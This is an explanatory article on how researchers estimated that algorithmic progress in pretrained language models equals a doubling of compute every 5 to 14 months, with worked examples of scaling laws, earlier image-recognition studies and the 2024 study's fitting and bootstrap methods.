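# How fast algorithms improve pretrained language models, measured in computing power: the estimate of a doubling every 5 to 14 months

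## What the claim says and how it is measured

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, and they have improved quickly since the early 2010s. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names computing power, algorithms and data as three inputs behind such progress. Researchers can measure computing power by counting arithmetic operations, but algorithms have no natural unit, so researchers usually measure them by how much computation they save. A method that reaches the same result as an older one with half the operations counts as twice as good.

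In March 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, announced an estimate made jointly with researchers at MIT FutureTech and Northeastern University. It said that pretrained language models had been improving at a pace "equivalent to doubling computational power every 5 to 14 months", beyond what larger computing budgets would explain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the announcement, estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. That figure comes from fitting a formula to the test results of some 231 models, and 5 to 14 months is its 95% confidence interval. The range therefore expresses uncertainty about one average rate, not changes in the rate over time.

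The estimate of Ho and colleagues, a doubling every 5 to 14 months, describes the gain from better methods when the computing budget stays the same. Growth in the physical computing power used for training is a separate trend, measured separately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. That is a doubling roughly every five months, so the two trends are easy to confuse.

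The models' performance improves by much less than a doubling, so the other misreading is to think that it doubles. Seeing how much less requires knowing the units in which researchers measure performance.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that may be whole words or parts of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages in which 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, often many billions. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a long stream of text, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training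 compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

The score for these predictions is the cross-entropy loss. The penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the loss is the average penalty. If a model gives the correct token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in three predictions, the penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.39, or 4. This means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, so lower is better on both scales. Ho and colleagues chose perplexity because many papers report it and because it converts directly into the loss that scaling formulas use.

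Loss falls slowly as models and training compute grow. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling a model's parameters, when nothing else limits it, multiplies the loss by only 0.95. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, loss is roughly inversely proportional to the twentieth root of training compute, so doubling compute lowers it by about 3.4 percent. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress reduces perplexity by around 10 percent, for example from 20 to about 18. A developer would have needed nearly three times as much compute to get the same improvement without better algorithms.

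### The scaling law

The link between performance and computation comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. The 2024 study builds on the one that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the next word of a text can't be predicted with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The first shrinks as N grows and the second as D grows. Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

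A second formula, C ≈ 6ND, estimates training compute C, in FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues explain the factor of 6 by counting operations per token. A model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process a token, or 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, 4N, for a total of 6N per training token. For models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues found that a detailed count of operations gave 0.99 to 1.10 times the formula's result.

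Two DeepMind models illustrate the formulas. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which by 6ND took about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues treat these as the same budget. The scaling law predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99 for Gopher and 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also did better on a large range of tests. Gopher had trained on too little text for its size, and Chinchilla's developers divided the computation better between model size and data. This counts as algorithmic progress, even though it involved no new kind of network and not many more chips.

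These worked figures are only illustrations, because the reported constants turned out to be faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding the printed values biased the predictions. This doesn't affect the 5-to-14-month estimate, because Ho and colleagues used the form of the formula but fitted their own constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) is more of a problem for the estimate. It found that the formula predicts large training runs poorly from small ones, and that the error grows with the gap in compute between them. The models in Ho and colleagues' 2024 dataset span more than eight orders of magnitude of compute. They also include older recurrent networks, although Hoffmann and colleagues made the formula for transformers.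 Ho and colleagues list their reliance on the formula as a limitation. They argue in its defence that other kinds of network also follow scaling laws and that many variants of their statistical model gave similar answers. This is reasonable, though most of the variants share the same basic form.

### From saved computation to a doubling time

Because performance depends on compute, an improvement in method can be measured in compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this. Researchers measure the performance of a model without the improvement, trained as efficiently as possible with compute C, and of a model with the improvement and the same C. They then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match the better result. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent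 gain. An innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a gain of 2.

Effective compute is the physical compute used in training multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Suppose methods become 8 times as efficient over two years. A run of 10^22 FLOP at the end of that period then has an effective compute of 8 × 10^22 FLOP, because the old methods would have needed that much compute to get the same result. If the run also uses 10 times as much physical compute as one at the start, effective compute has grown 80-fold, but only the factor of 8 is algorithmic progress. The doubling time in the claim is the time this algorithmic factor takes to double, which is 8 months in the example because it doubles three times in two years.

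A single doubling time averages over gains that can differ between small and large training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, points out that the usual picture assumes the same percentage reduction in compute for both. Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning their compute-equivalent gain changes with the size of the run. For example, Ho and colleagues calculated that a better balance between parameters and data reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about 4 at the scale of Google's much larger PaLM.

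Doubling times are also hard to compare by eye. A doubling time of T months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/T) and a five-year factor of 2^(60/T). For 8 months, the yearly factor is 2^(12/8), or about 2.83, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also uses for the study's central estimate. For comparison, the last row of the table shows Moore's law, the historical trend in computer hardware, taken as a doubling every two years.

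| Doubling time | Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year for the same performance | Efficiency gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3× | 19% | about 4,100× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 35% | about 180× |
| 14 months | 1.8× | 55% | about 20× |
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 1.4× | 71% | about 6× |

The compute requirements projected from the two ends of the published interval differ by a factor of about 3 after one year and about 210 after five. A level of performance that takes 10^24 FLOP to reach today would take about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP in five years at the fast end, and about 5 × 10^22 at the slow end. The two ends therefore give very different estimates of how soon a small organisation could reproduce today's best pretrained model. The table's figures also hold only if the rate stays steady for five years and applies to small models as well as large ones. Ho and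 colleagues warn against relying on that, because they saw no savings of 10,000-fold or more in their data, and they don't claim that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a very large one.

### What the measure takes in and what it leaves out

The term "algorithmic progress" is a little too narrow for what the study measured. A developer who trains on cleaner, better-chosen text needs less of it, and so less compute, to reach a given loss. Ho and colleagues could not separate this effect from that of better algorithms. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho calls the term "probably a bit of a misnomer" and suspects that better data account for most of the gains. Epoch AI's current page on the subject, *AI software progress*, uses the term "compute efficiency gains" and lists data quality and training techniques among their sources.

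The measure is also narrower than its name suggests, because it leaves out improvements made after pretraining. Developers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. They also connect it to tools such as a calculator or a search engine, and prompt it to work through problems in steps. Davidson and colleagues converted published results for such techniques into compute-equivalent gains. Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters with access to several tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20, for extra training that used about 0.1 percent of the compute of the original run. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5. However, they ran no experiments of their own and have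 little confidence in any single figure.

Gains of this kind also vary greatly by task. Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences, the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, was equivalent to increasing computing power more than 3,900-fold for following instructions, but it brought no gain on many other language tests. One therefore can't simply multiply these numbers by the pretraining rate to get a total.

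Reasoning models are the estimate's largest omission when it is applied to current systems. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in 2024. These models get additional training that rewards good chains of reasoning, and they spend more computation on each question before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o, probably the model that o1 grew out of, would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions, and on the order of 10 times as much across the science and mathematics tests examined. At an 8-month doubling time, a factor of 10 amounts to about 27 months of pretraining progress. The comparison is rough, since outsiders don't know for certain which models share a base, and part of the benefit comes from the longer computation when the model is used, which costs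 money with every question. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement. Even so, a rate that covers pretraining alone will understate how fast the finished systems have improved on mathematics and science.

The approach measures progress in predicting text. When MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, presented the study, Ho pointed out that this leaves out progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, which developers can tune a model to perform.

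The estimate also excludes hardware improvements. The study counts operations, so a chip that performs them twice as fast or at half the price does not change the count. The dollar cost of training, which OpenAI treats as a related but separate measure, depends on both the number of operations and the price of each. If the number of operations needed for a given model falls to 35 percent of its original level in a year and the price of an operation falls by a fifth, the cost falls to 28 percent of its original level.

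## Earlier estimates from image recognition

Researchers used image classifiers, programs that label photographs, to develop the two main ways of measuring algorithmic progress. One is to retrain old and new models and count the operations each needs to reach the same accuracy. The other is to collect published results and fit a formula that separates the effects of computing power and time. Both used ImageNet, a standard collection with about 1.28 million labelled training photographs. Retraining gave a doubling time of 16 months, and the fitted formula gave 9 months.

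### Retraining models to a fixed accuracy

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the compute that later networks needed in training to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the current wave of interest in the field. In their own training run, AlexNet put the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the test photographs. They trained 14 of the later networks from open-source code and got the figures for one more, EfficientNet, from its developers.

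A network's training compute is the number of operations per photograph, times the number of photographs, times the number of passes through the collection. The number of photographs is the same for every network, so it cancels out when two networks are compared. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per photograph, or 69.3 billion operations for each photograph in the collection. EfficientNet needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion, or 1.56 billion, so AlexNet took about 44 times as much compute. The table lists the networks that set a new record for efficiency.

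| Network | Date | Passes through the data | Billion operations per photograph | Saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

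A factor of 44 is about 5.46 doublings (log₂ 44). The first and last records are 84 months apart in OpenAI's public list, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), which gives an average of 15.4 months per doubling. A line fitted through all six records on a logarithmic scale gives 15.8 months, which matches the 16 that Hernandez and Brown report. Moore's law would have given a factor of about 11 over the same seven years.

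Newer networks didn't always need less compute. VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed about 38 percent more compute to match AlexNet's accuracy. Some of the reduction in compute came from choosing a suitable network size. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, a network built for higher accuracy, it matched AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times less compute.

Even in this controlled experiment, the result depends on choices about training. AlexNet had come within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30, but the doubling time would have changed only slightly, to about 17 months.

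The learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of examples changes the network, mattered more. Developers usually lower it in steps during training, and many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's accuracy right after the first step down. Hernandez and Brown therefore lowered it smoothly for every network they trained except AlexNet, which kept its original schedule. The change made little difference to final accuracy, but it often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. A factor of 4 is two doublings, out of 5.5 in the whole result.

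Hernandez and Brown still think that 44 is probably too low. Developers had tuned the later networks for final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly. The count also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever progress made AlexNet possible. An older method might have needed an enormous amount of compute to match AlexNet, but nobody ran that experiment. On the other hand, the study counts only the final training run, which could make 44 too high. It leaves out the compute that EfficientNet's developers used in an automated search for its design.

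The authors also found a doubling time of 17 months at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50. Progress was faster in translation, where they estimated a 61-fold reduction in compute over three years, and in Go, where DeepMind's AlphaZero needed about one-eighth as much compute as a predecessor from a year earlier. They warn that the Go figure reflects one research group's work over a short period, so it isn't comparable with a trend across a whole field.

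### Fitting a formula to published results

Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the rate without training anything. They gathered the published ImageNet results of more than a hundred models, along with each model's date, training compute and number of training images. They then fitted this formula:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

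D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data)

Accuracy is the share of photographs for which the model's single best guess is right, and compute and data are multiples of what AlexNet used. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because the two factors are multiplied, a shortage of compute or data limits accuracy. The year terms represent algorithmic progress.

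Doubling the compute adds α_compute × ln 2 to C, and t years of progress add α_year × t. The doubling time is the t that makes these equal, which is ln 2 × α_compute/α_year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated α_compute at 0.154 and α_year at 0.159, which gives 0.67 years, or about 8 months. To measure the uncertainty, they refitted the formula to random resamples of the dataset. The mean doubling time across these fits was 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. The interval includes the 16 months estimated from retraining, so the two results are statistically compatible.

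The year term for data was 0.019, which was not distinguishable from zero, so better methods in image recognition mostly saved compute rather than data. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a forum post on the study, attributes about 45 percent of the improvement in image classification to better algorithms, 45 percent to more compute and 10 percent to more data.

The interval is wide because quite different sets of constants fit the data about equally well. In 2 to 5 percent of the resampled datasets, the fitting procedure settled on a different set. Erdil and Besiroglu had too few early models to estimate a separate rate of progress for each year, so they assumed a constant rate. Their result is therefore an average over the decade and can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down.

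### Why the choice of threshold matters

Erdil and Besiroglu chose this approach because they distrusted any estimate that depends on a single level of accuracy. An old design can reach an easy level with a little more compute but might need an astronomical amount to reach a hard one, so the share of progress that seems to come from better algorithms can range from little to almost everything, depending on the level chosen. In their sensitivity test, the required compute halved every 7.7 months at an accuracy of 60 percent, every 6.7 months at 80 percent, every 5.4 months at 84 percent and every 0.67 months at 88 percent.

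Most of that change comes at the very top of the range, and the fitted constants suggest this is because the amount of data limits accuracy. With AlexNet's amount of data and the methods of 2012, the data factor σ(D) equals σ(1.783), or about 0.86, so according to the formula no amount of compute could have raised accuracy above 86 percent. Close to such a ceiling, a slight improvement in method replaces a vast amount of compute, and the halving time falls towards zero. The halving time at 88 percent is therefore a poor measure of how quickly researchers were improving their methods. The choice of target matters much less at lower accuracies, which is consistent with the retraining results, where the halving time is 16 months at AlexNet's level and 17 at ResNet-50's.

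The accuracy threshold doesn't explain why the two studies differ, although Erdil and Besiroglu give it as one of two reasons. AlexNet's accuracy on their measure is about 63 percent, and at that threshold their test gives a halving time of about 7.7 months, half the figure from the study that retrained models.

Their other reason is that the retrained networks all ran on modern software libraries, which leaves out the gains from better software. This is only partly convincing, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library performs the same operations in less time. Faster software could matter for models whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu inferred from training time. They often assumed that the chips for those models ran at 30 percent of peak speed, so faster software, by shortening training, would look like a reduction in compute.

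The choice of models may matter too. Erdil and Besiroglu left out networks designed by automated search, which appears to exclude EfficientNet, the source of the factor of 44. They also preferred models at the sizes their developers had intended, because the benefit of some innovations depends on scale. They cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature version of a modern vision transformer the same compute as a digit-recognition network from 1989, and the transformer did poorly.

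### Reinforcement learning and older fields of computing

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and experience is often scarce because, for example, a robot can practise only so many times. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) therefore used training curves from published papers to measure how many samples, or steps of interaction, algorithms needed to reach a fixed score. The number of samples halved every 10 to 18 months on a set of 57 Atari games. For simulated bodies learning to move, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the program received exact positions and every 4 to 9 months when it had only images. Ho and colleagues summarise the study's results as a halving every 5 to 18 months.

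These figures also depend heavily on the target. For a simulated one-legged robot, the halving time was 24 months at a score of 1,000 and 8 months at 3,000. The method used to fit the trend could matter even more. For one Atari target, where the record had changed only once in three years, Dorner's estimates ranged from 1.2 to 42.6 months depending on the method. If the trend for one walking task continued, an algorithm would be able to learn the task from a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

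An algorithm that needs fewer samples doesn't necessarily need less compute. Researchers made one Atari algorithm more than ten times as sample-efficient largely by having it update its network more often for each sample, and in one case this took 32 times as much compute per sample. Dorner's rates are therefore evidence that learning algorithms improved quickly, but they aren't doubling times for effective compute.

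Older fields of computing have longer records. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, and the mixed-integer version requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers. Ho and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes a comparison of solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020. Better algorithms made linear programming 9 times faster, a doubling roughly every six years, and the mixed-integer version 50 times faster, a doubling roughly every three and a half years. Hardware contributed a factor of 20. The same survey reports a speedup of more than 1,000-fold between 1988 and 1995, a doubling about every eight months. Progress in one field can evidently be very fast in some periods and fairly slow in others, which is a reason for caution about projecting any of these rates forward.

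The average speedups also leave out problems that used to be intractable. In a recent test set, 62 percent of the problems had taken more than 24 hours to solve 20 years earlier but now took 104 seconds on average. AlexNet poses the same difficulty because nobody measured how much computing power older methods would have needed to do as well.

SAT solvers are programs that check whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Ho and colleagues describe a "time leap challenge" in which researchers ran solvers from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms had improved performance about as much as two decades of better hardware.

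Not every field has improved like this. In a review of more than 100 families of algorithms, 30 to 43 percent had improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size, and many others had stagnated. Researchers tend to measure progress on popular problems that they already know have seen some, so image recognition and language modelling are probably not typical of computing as a whole.

### What each method requires

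Retraining requires working code for every model and the compute to train it again, which in practice limits it to a few models that need fairly little compute. But the experimenter can keep the data, the test and most of the training settings the same, so a difference in compute has fewer possible explanations. The main risks are an unrepresentative target and training settings that suit some models better than others.

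Fitting requires only published results, so it can cover many more models, including those that would be too expensive to train again. But their developers used different settings and amounts of tuning, and often didn't report the compute. The formula attributes everything that improved over the years to algorithms, so if developers simply became better at tuning models for ImageNet, that would count as algorithmic progress. Training compute grew over the same period, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of better algorithms. Ho and colleagues ran into this problem when they adapted the method to language models.

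## How the 2024 study arrived at 5 to 14 months

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula predicts how accurately a model labels images, so it doesn't suit language. Ho and colleagues instead added time to the scaling law for text. In March 2024 they estimated a doubling time of 5 to 14 months. They used largely the same method in the version published at a conference later that year, but reported a range of 2 to 22 months.

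### The dataset

The study measures performance by perplexity on three standard collections of text. Penn Treebank consists of newspaper articles, while WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 come from Wikipedia. The two WikiText collections have the same test text, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set and vocabulary. Researchers have reported results on these collections for many years, so the study can compare a model from 2012 with one from 2023.

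Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They could use only the models whose perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size they knew, which left about 231.

Many papers report a series of models. The researchers included only those that differed substantially in size or algorithm, or that had a different training or test dataset. If a paper had ten or more, they prioritized those with the lowest perplexity.

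Models from the same paper also tend to share code, data and tuning, so ten of them provide less information than ten models from separate laboratories. Treating them as independent would make the final estimate look too certain. One paper, on Meta's OPT models, had supplied 14 models. The main analysis therefore uses at most three per paper. This limit removes another 35 to 50 models, depending on the version of the study, so the main fit may rest on fewer than 200.

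The researchers also left out five kinds of model that they expected to scale differently from the rest:

- models with a retrieval mechanism, which look up passages in a separate store of text while making predictions
- compressed or pruned models, from which developers have removed parameters
- models whose design came from an automated search
- distilled models, which learn by imitating another model
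- cache models, which adjust their predictions to the words that have just appeared in the text

Some of these techniques can greatly change how many parameters or how much data a model needs, so the estimate doesn't cover whatever computing power they save.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured the amount of training data, D, by counting every token a model processed in training, including repeats. For simplicity, Ho and colleagues' main analysis counts each token in the dataset only once. If a model goes through a dataset of 100 million tokens ten times, its D is therefore 100 million, and 6ND gives only a tenth of the computation used to train it.

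### Adding time to the scaling law

In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, loss depends only on the number of parameters N and the amount of data D. Two models of the same size with the same data would have the same loss, even if one was ten years newer. Ho and colleagues therefore replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with the publication date:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

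D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date in years, including fractions, and Y₀ is a reference date. A model's effective parameters are the number of parameters that a model built with the methods of the reference date would need to do equally well. For example, if α′ were 0.1, a model with 1 billion parameters published five years after the reference date would have about 1.65 billion effective parameters (1 billion × e^0.5). Effective data is defined in the same way.

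Putting these quantities into the scaling law gives:

L = E + (A/N^α_param) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β_data) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

The exponents α_param and β_data determine how quickly the loss falls as developers add parameters or data. The time coefficients α_year and β_year determine how quickly it falls each year when the amounts of parameters and data stay the same. If β_year is 0.036, the part of the loss that comes from limited data shrinks by about 3.5 percent a year.

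The growth rate of effective data, β′, is β_year/β_data. The division converts a reduction in loss into the amount of data that would have had the same effect. Effective data have doubled when e^(β′T) = 2, which gives the doubling time T_D, and the same step gives T_N for effective parameters:

T_D = ln 2 × β_data/β_year

T_N = ln 2 × α_param/α_year

Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is proportional to N_eff × D_eff. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, and a doubling time is ln 2 divided by a growth rate. The doubling time of effective compute is therefore:

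T_C = 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D)

Suppose effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12. In one year, effective parameters grow by a factor of 1.41 and effective data by a factor of 2, for a combined factor of 2.83. The formula gives a doubling time of 1/(1/24 + 1/12), or 8 months, which corresponds to the same yearly growth.

### Choosing among 90 versions

The formula leaves several questions open, such as whether the rate of progress is the same on all three text collections, and whether better methods also change the exponents, so that new models benefit more from each additional parameter. Ho and colleagues wrote 15 versions of the formula and fitted each with six settings for regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that makes the fit less likely to follow chance patterns in the data. This gave 90 combinations.

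The researchers compared the candidate formulas by leave-one-out cross-validation. They set aside one language model, fitted the formula to all the others and used it to predict the loss of the missing one. They repeated this for every model in the dataset and averaged the squared errors. A formula with too many coefficients can match the data it was fitted to very closely and still do badly on this test, because that data doesn't include the model it has to predict.

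The table shows the best result for seven versions, including two that the researchers ran only for comparison. The numbers come from the study.

| Version | How it treats progress | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Model 10 | Separate constants and separate rates of progress for each text collection | 0.0485 |
| Model 7 | Separate constants, one rate of progress | 0.0486 |
| Model 15 | As model 7, but exponents can also change over time | 0.0486 |
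| Model 1 | Same constants and same rate for all collections | 0.0523 |
| Model 14 | Progress only through changing exponents | 0.0630 |
| Model 16 | No algorithmic progress | 0.0631 |
| Model 18 | Total compute in place of separate N and D | 0.7205 |

Model 10 had the lowest error, but the researchers reasonably preferred model 7, whose error is only about 0.2 percent higher. Model 7 has fewer coefficients and produces one rate of progress, whereas model 10 produces a separate rate for each text collection, leaving someone to decide how to combine them.

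Model 7 had an R² of about 0.91, which means that its predictions accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in loss among the models set aside. Most of this comes from the effects of size and data, so it is weaker support for the estimated rate of progress than it sounds. Model 16 has no time trend, and its error in the table corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.88. Adding a time trend reduces the squared error by about 23 percent, which is better evidence for algorithmic progress. Letting only the exponents change makes almost no difference to the error, so the researchers concluded that this form of progress had been negligible in their data.

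Model 18 did by far the worst, although it might seem the most natural choice for a study of compute. It treats all ways of dividing the same compute between parameters and training data as equally good, so it predicts that a model with one parameter and 10^24 training tokens would perform as well as one with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. This error matters in practice because the ratio of parameters to training tokens varies by more than five orders of magnitude across the dataset. Model 18 also tended to give doubling times of 1 to 5 months, which the researchers considered implausible.

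Most versions, including model 7, leave out E, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. Ho and colleagues dropped it because they couldn't estimate it well from their data and it made little difference to the doubling time. It should matter little because the doubling time compares how much a year of progress lowers the loss with how much extra compute lowers it, and adding a constant to the loss changes neither. When the researchers put E back, the central estimate was 8.8 months. But the fitted E for WikiText-103 was almost exactly zero, so the formula hardly changed for that collection and the test was weak.

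Without E, the formula also implies that enough parameters and data would bring the loss to zero, which is impossible for real text, so Ho and colleagues warn against using their coefficients to decide how large a model to train. Their exponents are 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data, much smaller than the 0.34 and 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Ho and colleagues suspect that the range of their data is responsible. About 80 percent of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and the competing scaling laws have similar slopes over that range.

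### A worked example

For fitting, the researchers wrote model 7 in this form:

L = e^(α_const − α_year(Y − Y₀) − α_param ln(N/N₀)) + e^(β_const − β_year(Y − Y₀) − β_data ln(D/D₀))

This is the same scaling law without E. N₀ and D₀ are the smallest values of N and D in the dataset, and the constants A and B have become α_const and β_const. The constants apply to WikiText-103, and the model adds a correction to each for the other two collections. The estimates from March 2024 were:

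| Coefficient | What it controls | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α_const | Starting size of the parameter term | 0.913 | 0.000 to 1.208 |
| α_const, PTB | Correction for Penn Treebank | 0.000 | −0.008 to 0.185 |
| α_const, WT2 | Correction for WikiText-2 | 0.055 | −0.119 to 0.176 |
| α_year | Yearly progress in the use of parameters | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |
| α_param | Benefit of more parameters | 0.068 | 0.045 to 0.127 |
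| β_const | Starting size of the data term | 0.771 | 0.233 to 1.293 |
| β_const, PTB | Correction for Penn Treebank | 0.176 | −0.006 to 0.285 |
| β_const, WT2 | Correction for WikiText-2 | 0.095 | −0.081 to 0.317 |
| β_year | Yearly progress in the use of data | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |
| β_data | Benefit of more data | 0.040 | 0.023 to 0.062 |

On WikiText-103, a model from the reference date with 1,000 times the smallest number of parameters and 1,000 times the smallest amount of data has a predicted loss of 3.20, which is a perplexity of 24.5. The loss is the sum of the parameter term, e^(0.913 − 0.068 × 6.91) = 1.56, and the data term, e^(0.771 − 0.040 × 6.91) = 1.64, where 6.91 is the natural logarithm of 1,000.

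For a model published a year later with the same size and amount of data, the parameter term is multiplied by e^(−0.004) and the data term by e^(−0.036). The terms become 1.55 and 1.58, so the loss is 3.13 and the perplexity is 23.0. Almost all of the drop in loss, 0.058 out of 0.064, comes from the data term.

The next step is to find how much compute would have given the same improvement with the old methods:

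- Effective parameters grow at 0.004/0.068, or 0.059 a year. They double in ln 2/0.059 years, which is nearly 12 years.
- Effective data grow at 0.036/0.040, or 0.90 a year. They double in ln 2/0.90 years, or 9.2 months.
- Effective compute grows at 0.059 + 0.90, or 0.96 a year. It doubles in ln 2/0.96 years, or 8.7 months.

A developer using the old methods would have needed 1.06 times as many parameters and 2.46 times as much data, and therefore 2.6 times as much compute.

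Perplexity falls by about 6 percent in this example, while Ho and colleagues give a round figure of 10 percent per year. For a model of the smallest size, the coefficients imply a reduction of about 8 percent. Either way, a year of progress is small compared with the formula's errors. A squared error of 0.0486 corresponds to a typical error of 0.22 in the loss, or about 25 percent in perplexity, which is roughly as much as three years of progress. The trend can be detected only because the fit averages over many models.

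### The check with an optimal division of compute

Adding the two growth rates is simple, but if almost all the progress is in the use of data, a developer might not be able to exchange that gain for compute at the rate used in the formula. The researchers therefore calculated the doubling time in another way.

The researchers found the values of N and D that gave the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget C, then did the same for 2C. The difference between the two losses is the benefit of doubling compute. They then kept N and D at their values for C and calculated how long better methods would take to reduce the loss by the same amount. The median estimate was 8.6 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.5. The simple formula gave 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3.

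With the coefficients in the table, both calculations give 8.7 months. This agreement supports the algebra but adds little evidence for the rate. When a developer has divided compute in the best way, a 1 percent increase in parameters lowers the loss by as much as a 1 percent increase in data. If it didn't, shifting compute from one to the other would improve the model. A small gain in efficiency therefore saves the same amount of compute whether it applies to parameters or data, so the two results must be nearly equal.

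Loss depends only weakly on compute in this fit. The exponents imply that doubling compute lowers the loss by about 1.7 percent when compute is divided optimally between parameters and data. That is half the reduction given by the rule of thumb that loss falls with the twentieth root of compute, which Ho and colleagues derived only roughly from the exponents for parameters and data. The doubling times don't depend on that rule.

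### How resampling produced the range

A single fit gives one doubling time but doesn't show how much it might have differed if the researchers had found other papers. Ho and colleagues estimated this variation with the bootstrap, which treats the data already collected as a stand-in for all the data that could have been collected.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, explains the method with a student who measured television commercials. Ten half-hours of basic cable averaged 9.21 minutes of commercials each. The bootstrap draws ten values at random from these measurements and puts each value back before drawing the next, so some values come up several times and others not at all. The average of this resample is a little different from 9.21. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the averages ran from 8.38 to 9.99 minutes, which is the 95% confidence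 interval.

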